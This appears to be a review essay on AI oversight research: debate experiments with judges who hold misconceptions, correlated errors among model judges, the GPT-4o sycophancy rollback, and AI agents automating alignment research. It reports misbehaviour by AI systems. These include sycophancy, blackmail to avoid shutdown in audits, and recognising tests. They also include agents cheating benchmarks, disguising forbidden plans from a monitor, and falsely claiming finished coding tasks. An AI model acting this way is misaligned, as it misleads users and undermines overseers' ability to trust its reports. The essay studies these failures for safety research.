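The persuasive effects may be smaller in everyday life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment. But a debate judge has to read the arguments closely, as participants in a laboratory study do. Judges may also face AI debaters that are more persuasive than any human. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

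### Whether an opponent can expose the tricks

Supporters of debate can reply that an opponent who wants to win has a strong incentive to point out these tricks, whether they are empty jargon, fallacies or false statistics. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, where the questions had known answers, debate made human judges more accurate and consultancy did not.

The detective debates did not test this reply. When Gefei Liu and colleagues added a rhetorical device to one side's argument, they left the other side's turns unchanged, so the opponent could not respond to it. They conclude that rhetoric can sway judges even when the other side can respond, but their results apply only to an opponent that ignores the device. A fairer test would let the opponent read the altered argument and answer it. This test could also be run on contested questions, because researchers can measure how much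 the device shifts judges' verdicts without knowing which side is right.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had a model argue for or against it. Most of the theories were false. In the first of four studies, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1 points. The difference in size between the two effects could be due to chance. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than those against it.

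After people heard a model argue for a theory, a second conversation corrected the false claims, and belief fell by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. This suggests that pointing out falsehoods can undo their effect. But the researchers also told participants that the first model had misled them, whereas a debate judge hears only an accusation from a rival. A dishonest debater could also reply to corrections or falsely accuse an honest opponent, and the study tested neither. In the mathematics experiments, critics trained to win learned tricks of their own.

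Some misleading arguments contain no falsehood to expose. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, the average increase in belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, partly because the model sometimes refused to argue for the theory or ended up arguing against it. When it complied, it could still mislead people by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out context. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) makes a similar theoretical argument that a protocol can produce the correct verdict from accurate statements and still not control what else the debate leads the judge to believe. An opponent would have to supply the missing context and persuade the judge that it matters.

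One false count defeats an argument in the prime-counting debate, but a political argument may rest on twenty loosely connected claims. An opponent limited to 100 or 200 words per turn could rebut only a few of them, and the rest would still seem to support the conclusion. The judge could distrust everything a debater says after one exposed error, but that would also punish honest mistakes. If the two sides agree on the facts but disagree about how much weight to give liberty or equality, the opponent has no error to expose.

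## Supervisors who share a misconception

A judge who enters a debate with a misconception is a harder test for an oversight method than one who simply knows little. If the judge believes that nobody has ever built a supersonic airliner, a debater making a false claim about one needs only an argument that fits that belief. A judge who knows little guesses, and is right about half the time when there are two possible answers. A judge with a misconception gets most of the affected questions wrong, often with confidence, and agrees with everyone who shares the misconception.

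As the theory of systematic errors predicts, extra labels from people who share a false belief repeat the mistake, so a majority vote selects the wrong answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. In its framework, a strong model trained briefly on biased labels does not converge on the truth, however many labels it gets.

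### Counting independent judges

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine language models from seven model families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

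effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

Here *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 effective votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would have only 1 / 0.391 = 2.6 effective votes.

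The panel's majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as its best member. If the nine judges had kept their individual error rates but made their errors independently, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs. Methods that gave more weight to better judges closed at most 11% of the gap between 72% and 94%, even when they used the correct answers to set the weights. Some of the pairs were ambiguous, and the 100 people disagreed about them too, but Kohli estimates that this explains only a small part of the gap.

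Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialized decision models tended to make the same errors in rubric grading.

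### Creating mistaken supervisors

To test an oversight method against a misconception, researchers need supervisors who have one. They can recruit people who already hold a false belief, but this takes a lot of screening. They can also choose topics that invite a wrong guess. For example, astronomers have photographed black holes, but a supervisor could easily assume this is impossible because no light escapes from one.

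The easiest way to give a model supervisor a misconception is to prompt it to answer as someone who holds the false belief. However, the prompt doesn't remove the model's existing knowledge, so the model may only be role-playing. Fine-tuning could instill the belief more deeply. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to reproduce specific student misconceptions. The training also made the models worse at solving problems correctly, unless the researchers mixed in correct examples. Without those examples, an experimenter might end up testing a generally weak supervisor instead of one with a specific misconception.

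Experimenters can corrupt labels by a rule, such as marking every answer correct if it cites a professor. They then know which labels are wrong and why, but a rule this simple may be easier or harder for a model to learn than a real human belief.

### Beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 skeptics to serve as judges. The skeptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. One claim concerned whether homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

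Each judge first marked a claim as true or false. Copies of GPT-4o then acted as debaters or as a consultant for three rounds, and the judge could question them. The models could cite both reliable sources and misinformation. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 63% → 56% | 64% → 71% |
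| Skeptical | 59% → 64% | 62% → 69% |
| All | 61% → 60% | 63% → 70% |

Consultancy did the most harm when a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. About half of these judges abandoned their correct answer. Overall, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies, compared with 9% of debates.

The evidence for debate is much weaker for the skeptics. Their accuracy rose by seven points with debate and five with consultancy, and the difference in final accuracy could be due to chance. They also started out nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges. If the claims had depended on their misconceptions, the skeptics should have started out wrong more often than right. But many claims, such as whether men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus, had little to do with those beliefs. The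 experiment is therefore better evidence that debate helps people with different outlooks than that it corrects a false belief.

The comparison may also favor debate because of how the researchers chose the judges. All 68 people took part in the consultancies, which came first. For the debates, the researchers kept 51 who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had more practice by then. Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, so they did not know much more about the claims, but careful reasoners might gain more from any discussion.

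In a second study, GPT-4o judged debates using personas based on the participants' demographics and beliefs. It was right in 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew its persona and 77.3% when they did not, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human judges. Rahman and colleagues see this as promising for automated oversight.

However, the personas did not make the model judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with them on 66% of claims with personas and 68% without. The model with personas was right 78.5% of the time and the people 70.1%, so they would agree on 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. Because the model with personas was more accurate than the people, it is a poor stand-in for their misconceptions.

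The researchers also tested model judges on 184 claims about climate change. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer sharply reduced the judges' accuracy, while debate gave more stable results. A judge who always answered "true" would have been right about 80% of the time. No people took part in this test, so it is unclear whether the human results extend beyond COVID-19.

### Beliefs about unfamiliar technology

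The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues came closer to testing a shared misconception. In each of its ten topics, which included supersonic aircraft and images of black holes, true specific claims went with a true general belief and false claims with a false belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably doubt that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and may prefer the false claim that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

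The researchers asked people which general belief they held and kept the two groups roughly equal in size. Each person then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, limited to 100 words per turn. Across all its conditions, the study analyzed 507 human judgments. The main comparison covers 80 people in consultancy and 92 in debate:

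| Judge's belief about the topic | Consultancy, before and after | Debate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% → 58% | 62% → 70% |
| Wrong | 38% → 34% | 20% → 44% |
| All | 51.3% → 48.8% | 41.3% → 57.6% |

Before the debate, people with a misconception about the topic chose the correct statement only 20% of the time, far below chance. After the debate, 13 of these 45 people switched to the right answer and 2 switched away from it, but the group was still wrong more often than right.

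The overall gain from debate was statistically significant, but the gain among mistaken judges alone was not after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. The debate group started ten points lower than the consultancy group, and the two groups' final accuracy differed by only nine points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The researchers also did not have experts check the statements.

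Judges became more confident after both procedures, but more so after consultancy, where their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100 with no gain in accuracy. A developer who relied on the judges' confidence would have preferred consultancy, the worse method.

A judge might accept one corrected fact and still keep the underlying misconception. To test this, the researchers showed another 89 people a debate about one claim and then asked them about a different claim on the same topic. Among those who were wrong about the topic, accuracy was 31% on the claim they answered before the debate and 48% on the claim they answered afterward. The correction may have carried over, but the sample was too small to tell.

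Model judges started from a different position. Without an assigned belief, they usually knew the answer already, and debate significantly helped only GPT-5.2, whose accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. When the researchers assigned half of the judges a false belief through their instructions, the results varied by model:

| Model told to hold the false belief | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
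| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 20% |

Each judge had instructions to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments. The researchers also tried to steer the internal activity of small open models toward personas, such as a person afraid of flying. This steering alone produced the intended belief in only 58% of cases, so the judges often lacked the misconception they were meant to have.

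### Juries with a mistaken majority

Carro and colleagues then tested whether a jury could do better than a single judge. They grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 juries of three and counted the votes. A simple majority was right 43% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterward. Giving more weight to confident jurors raised the final figure to 65.3%, the highest in the human experiments. But the weighted results depended heavily on what most of the jurors believed at the outset:

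| Belief of most jurors about the topic | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 72% | 86% |
| Wrong | 19% | 44% |
| All juries | 46% | 65% |

Voting therefore did not solve the problem of a shared misconception. The overall result was good because in half of the juries the majority was right about the topic. If nearly everyone held the false belief, as may happen on questions that experts get wrong, most juries would resemble those in the second row.

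Discussion did not improve accuracy either. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in small groups. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

Among models, discussion could favor the wrong side. The researchers set up panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned the true belief to some and the false belief to the others. After reading a debate, the judges discussed it with one another. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer:

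| Panel | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 26% | 18% |
| Seven copies of one model | 17% | 9% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 19% | 26% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11% | 28% |

In uniform panels, judges with the right answer gave it up more often than mistaken judges corrected theirs, even though the correct judges had reported more confidence. Forcing a panel of three copies to reach a consensus lowered its accuracy from 49% to 44%. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

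Diversity may explain the improvement, but judges on the mixed panels differed in both underlying model and demographic persona, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The uniform panels are weak evidence that false positions are more persuasive in general, because the instructions may have made judges hold the false belief more firmly than the true one. Increasing a panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve accuracy in any protocol tested.

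### Trusting a model that is usually right

Supervisors can also share a belief about the model itself. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. This belief was true, but it could still lead them all to make the same mistake when the model was wrong.

In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose questions so that the model's initial answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer.

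Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, much like a one-round debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. They did better than the other participants on questions where the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that analysis.

The conversations help explain how people caught the model's mistakes. In 72 cases, someone gave the right answer although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent with one another. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) identifies the same limit when models check one another, because a consistent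 error they all share produces no contradictions.

The second experiment gave people more time and better resources. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read a written answer from GPT-4, spent about 20 minutes researching it online and then gave their verdict. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers than before, including the wrong ones.

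Recchia and colleagues also reexamined the data from Bowman and colleagues' early sandwiching experiment, in which people using a chat model did better than either the people or the model alone. On the specialist questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people often gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. That strategy can raise accuracy without real scrutiny of the model's answers, but it will stop doing so once models know everything their supervisors know.

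### Misconceptions about values

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the right answer. Carro and colleagues left out subjective questions because a change of mind on those would not show better judgment.

Some value judgments rest on factual misconceptions, which researchers could use to test oversight methods. Suppose a judge opposes a road toll because she wrongly believes most of the drivers who would pay it are poor. Experimenters could give one group this false information and a similar group the correct figures, then have the misinformed group judge a debate about the toll. If the debate worked, the misinformed group's verdicts would move toward those of the informed group. The experimenters would only need to know what people with these values think when they have the facts, not whether the toll is a good idea.

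A judge can also apply her own values inconsistently, for example by approving of a tactic when her party uses it and condemning it when the other party does. Researchers could swap the parties' names and measure whether debate makes the two verdicts more alike. However, a judge could still give the same wrong verdict both times.

These tests do not cover moral mistakes that nearly everyone makes. In a society where most people accepted slavery, a panel of respected citizens would have labeled a judge who opposed it as mistaken. When people disagree even though they accept the same facts and apply their values consistently, there may be no misconception to correct. An experimenter who counted movement toward the majority as success would then be measuring conformity.

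### Which methods have faced this test

Debate is the main oversight method researchers have tested with mistaken supervisors, and they have used only fixed debaters. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues trained models to win debates. Such training could teach debaters to exploit a judge's misconceptions, so these results may overstate how well debate works.

Burns and colleagues came closest to testing shared misconceptions in weak-to-strong training when they made the teacher's mistakes easy for the student to copy. A more direct test would train the student on labels from people like the mistaken judges in Carro and colleagues' study.

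Wen and colleagues compared their method for training without outside labels against human labels on a task where models are better than people. Five annotators labeled 48 examples and were right 54% of the time. On new questions, people were right about 60% of the time, while the label-free method reached 80%, as good as training with correct labels. A prompt containing the human labels did worse. But 54% is close to guessing if the two answers are equally common, so these annotators were probably bad at the task rather than misled. A false belief that is common in the model's pretraining data would be a harder test. The closest evidence on this, and on easy-to-hard generalization, comes from Canavan and colleagues, who used political statements.

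Researchers seem to have tested learned verifiers least in this way, although mathematics would be a good place to start. Experimenters could fine-tune a small model to treat (*a* + *b*)² as equal to *a*² + *b*², have it label solutions, and train a verifier on those labels. If only 2% of the problems involved this step, a verifier that had learned the misconception could still be right 98% of the time. The experimenters would have to score the affected problems separately to see whether the verifier rejected the correct rule. On a judgment-heavy task, they would first have to work out which questions the misconception affects.

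## Evidence from deployed models and automated alignment research

Developers already train deployed models on people's approval, without an answer key. OpenAI did so in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

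### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and helpfulness. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

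A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user approval makes up 20% of the reward, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.66 to 0.58. If a second change raises that share to 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.66 to 0.62. Testing either change alone would reveal no problem.

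OpenAI's usual checks before release mostly looked good. The model did well on offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, including evaluations of its behavior. The small number of users who received the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who chat with each model before launch felt that its behavior was "slightly off". They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's release process included no test for it. The company launched the model because users had responded well.

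The A/B test was a weaker check than it seemed, because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward. A model trained to win approval will do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not its replies have improved. The expert testers' doubts were vague but had a different basis, which made them more valuable than they seemed.

OpenAI finished releasing its GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Its first public account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI later committed to testing for sycophancy before release and to blocking launches over qualitative warnings, even when A/B tests look good.

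One incident can establish that approval-based training fails in practice, but not how often or exactly why. OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither account compares the update with a version trained without the thumbs-up signal. The case is also weak evidence of how reliable expert testers are in general. The public learned of their doubts because the model turned out badly, and would probably never hear about a good model that testers had disliked. Flattery is also easy to notice, whereas users might take much longer to discover that a model had become better at defending wrong answers.

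### Judge-scored audits at Anthropic

A later account from another developer, Anthropic, is more mixed. In January 2026, Leike, who now works there, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that the company had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. His best guess is that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for do not benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to add. This guess fits the writing benchmark by Ying and colleagues, where reasoning did not consistently help general-purpose judges.

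Anthropic had more success with automated audits. In an audit, researchers give one model a scenario, such as an imminent shutdown, and that model tries to get the model under test to misbehave. A separate model then scores the transcript. Leike calls this the best available measure of alignment, though a very imperfect one. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved much better in September 2025 than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. After the team added some targeted training data, a group of behaviors that includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown fell to almost zero and stayed there.

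Models might score well on audits only because they recognize the tests. Anthropic found that one dataset had made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognize tests. After the team removed the dataset, the model recognized them less often and misbehaved less, which is some evidence against that explanation. In a reply to a reader, Leike said he would be skeptical if audits were the only evidence, but that interpretability tools, researchers' own investigations and daily use by millions of people also suggest that models have improved.

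The audits therefore seem to have guided training well, at least for the behaviors they target. But a judge can recognize blackmail more easily than a slightly too agreeable reply, so success with the first is weak evidence about the second.

### AI agents that reduce known failures

Developers also want AI systems to take over alignment research, the work of making models behave as people intend. Much of this work relies on judgment, but Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, looked for a part that requires little judgment. They chose ten kinds of bad behavior that public benchmarks already measure. Agents can use the benchmarks to check whether a fix works, and they can run experiments much faster than people can. The researchers also considered this work safer to automate than research whose quality people have to judge.

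For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a way to train a small open model and describe it in a short paper before seeing any results, so that it could not change its explanation afterward. Once a monitor had approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the score was

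share of gap closed = (trained model's score − untrained model's score) / (1 − untrained model's score)

This formula uses a perfect score as its ceiling, unlike the performance gap recovered (PGR). The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would score 30%, and a method that made no improvement on one of them would score 0.

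| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's real goal | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its text | 60% |
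| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents made the least progress on sycophancy, the failure in the GPT-4o update, although Chen and colleagues used different benchmarks, and often different models, for each row.

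For all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved results both on the benchmarks the agents optimized and on one they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing nearly always did better than the untrained model in automated audits, and they also worked on larger models. However, when agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. A developer using this approach therefore needs several good measures of the same failure.

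The researchers also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On jailbreaks, for example, it closed 67% of the gap, compared with 10% for the best human idea. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the one with the highest score. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the highest of so many also exaggerates how well that method works.

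Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference either. This is good evidence that agents can find effective methods when a score shows which ones work, but not that they can choose well without a score. On TASTE, where models had to compare research proposals without running any experiments, none of the 19 models first tested matched the estimated performance of experts.

### Judgment behind the benchmarks

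The first version of the paper says that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. However, a language model scores some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and scored the main audits. People also had to choose the benchmarks, after reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate. The revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, drops the word "objective" and says the methods "largely" preserve the models' other abilities. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) argues that designing benchmarks is more like conceptual research, which depends on judgment, than like running experiments.

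Anthropic announced that the agents had found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the study's check would have missed any drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. But chance alone would rarely lower all ten scores, so the training probably did some harm.

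The agents also sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it created training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some cases fell into more than one group). None of these methods became a reported result. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, also made the final decision about whether they had cheated. It may have missed tricks that it would also have found convincing, so the true rate of cheating could be higher.

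In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It made more than 50 attempts over about 60 hours. Its best dataset had only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap on the audits. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result was more encouraging than the production trial in the April 2026 weak-to-strong project, where the gain was within the noise. But the agent had optimized for the same kind of audit that the researchers used to report the result, so some of the improvement may reflect the judge's preferences. The researchers also caution that the audits cover only ten failures and that the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

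### Safety assessments that reviewers cannot check

Bowkis and colleagues examine the parts of alignment research that have no benchmark. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to align the next, while people hand over more and more of the work. Before deploying a new agent, developers would need an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the agent is not scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Bowkis and colleagues argue that this assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even if the agents producing it were not trying to deceive anyone.

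Nobody can safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to cause a disaster. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and people may systematically misjudge how much this evidence proves.

Researchers must then combine the evidence, and treating related papers as independent can make the risk look much too small. Suppose developers initially put the chance that an agent is scheming at 50%, and each of ten papers doubles the odds that it is not. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, which leaves a risk of about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the papers provide no evidence. The risk is then 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or about 10%, which is roughly a hundred times the first estimate, even if every paper reported its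 results correctly.

Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval leaves the errors reviewers miss. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer would not think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model taking it. Copies of the same model are likely to make the same errors, and they can produce more research than people have time to review carefully.

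Bowkis and colleagues support this argument with examples from the history of science and the behavior of current models. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work, but they are weaker evidence that such work will get past expert review, because evaluators caught these cases.

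Chen and colleagues' study offers some evidence that automated researchers think alike. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general type of training. The agents had also read the same survey of earlier research and could see one another's results, so their shared model does not fully explain the similarity. Using the same method does not mean they were all wrong, but if that method had a flaw that the benchmarks missed, nearly all of their work on the problem would have shared it.

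In most fields, later experiments eventually expose mistaken judgments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research cannot count on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. OpenAI corrected its mistake with GPT-4o by watching what happened after release and restoring the old version, but a correction like that might come too late for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

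### The case for making more research measurable

Leike is more optimistic. He accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but points out that researchers can already measure progress in much of the field. They use PGR for weak-to-strong training, automated audits for production models, and simulated attacks to test whether safeguards could contain a hostile model. In other areas, he suggests, they could write a rubric, let agents optimize for it, and revise it until it was hard to exploit.

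Leike also argues that human researchers do not have to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build an automated researcher that they trust and that is about as good as they are. They could check its work, because alignment research is their own field, and it could then work on aligning a superintelligence. Agents could make up for poor research taste by trying many ideas, including ones an expert would skip, and repeating the most interesting results. According to Leike, decisions that require taste take up very little of his team's research time.

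The April project was an attempt to extend this approach to less measurable work. In a post about it, Leike (2026) wrote that the team had its agents study weak supervision because most alignment research requires taste to evaluate. The agents can use PGR to find which methods work on tasks with known labels. If one of those methods proved reliable, developers could use it to train agents on problems where people can give only weak supervision.

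Jacob Pfau, a co-author of Bowkis and colleagues' paper, objected in a comment on Leike's essay that people cannot separate the judgment from the rest of the research to check it. An agent that writes code for an experiment makes dozens of small decisions, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. If closely related models make all these decisions, nobody with a different perspective can catch a shared mistake. Another commenter argued that researchers can calculate PGR but it does not capture what makes the problem hard.

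Leike replied to Pfau that people will keep reviewing important results for some time, which will let them correct shared errors, and that most small decisions don't matter much. But he agreed that improving models' performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the weakest points in the plan.

Leike relies mostly on measurements, such as better audit results and agents that raised PGR. These show that AI can speed up research once people have chosen a good measure. Bowkis and colleagues rely more on argument. The errors that worry them most are ones reviewers would miss, so a good record in expert review would be consistent with either view.

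Human review and repeated experiments, which Leike relies on, would help catch random errors that experts miss, but not systematic ones, such as a mistaken assumption that the experts share. The April project does not show which kind of error experts tend to miss, because its teacher was a small model and not a human expert.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest several tests. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a project completed after their training data ends and see whether they reach the right conclusions. They could ask agents to predict sets of related events, which would test how well the agents combine evidence that is not independent. One team could instruct an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, helped by other agents, tried to find them. That would measure how often deliberate errors get past reviewers, though an agent's unintended mistakes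 might be harder to find.
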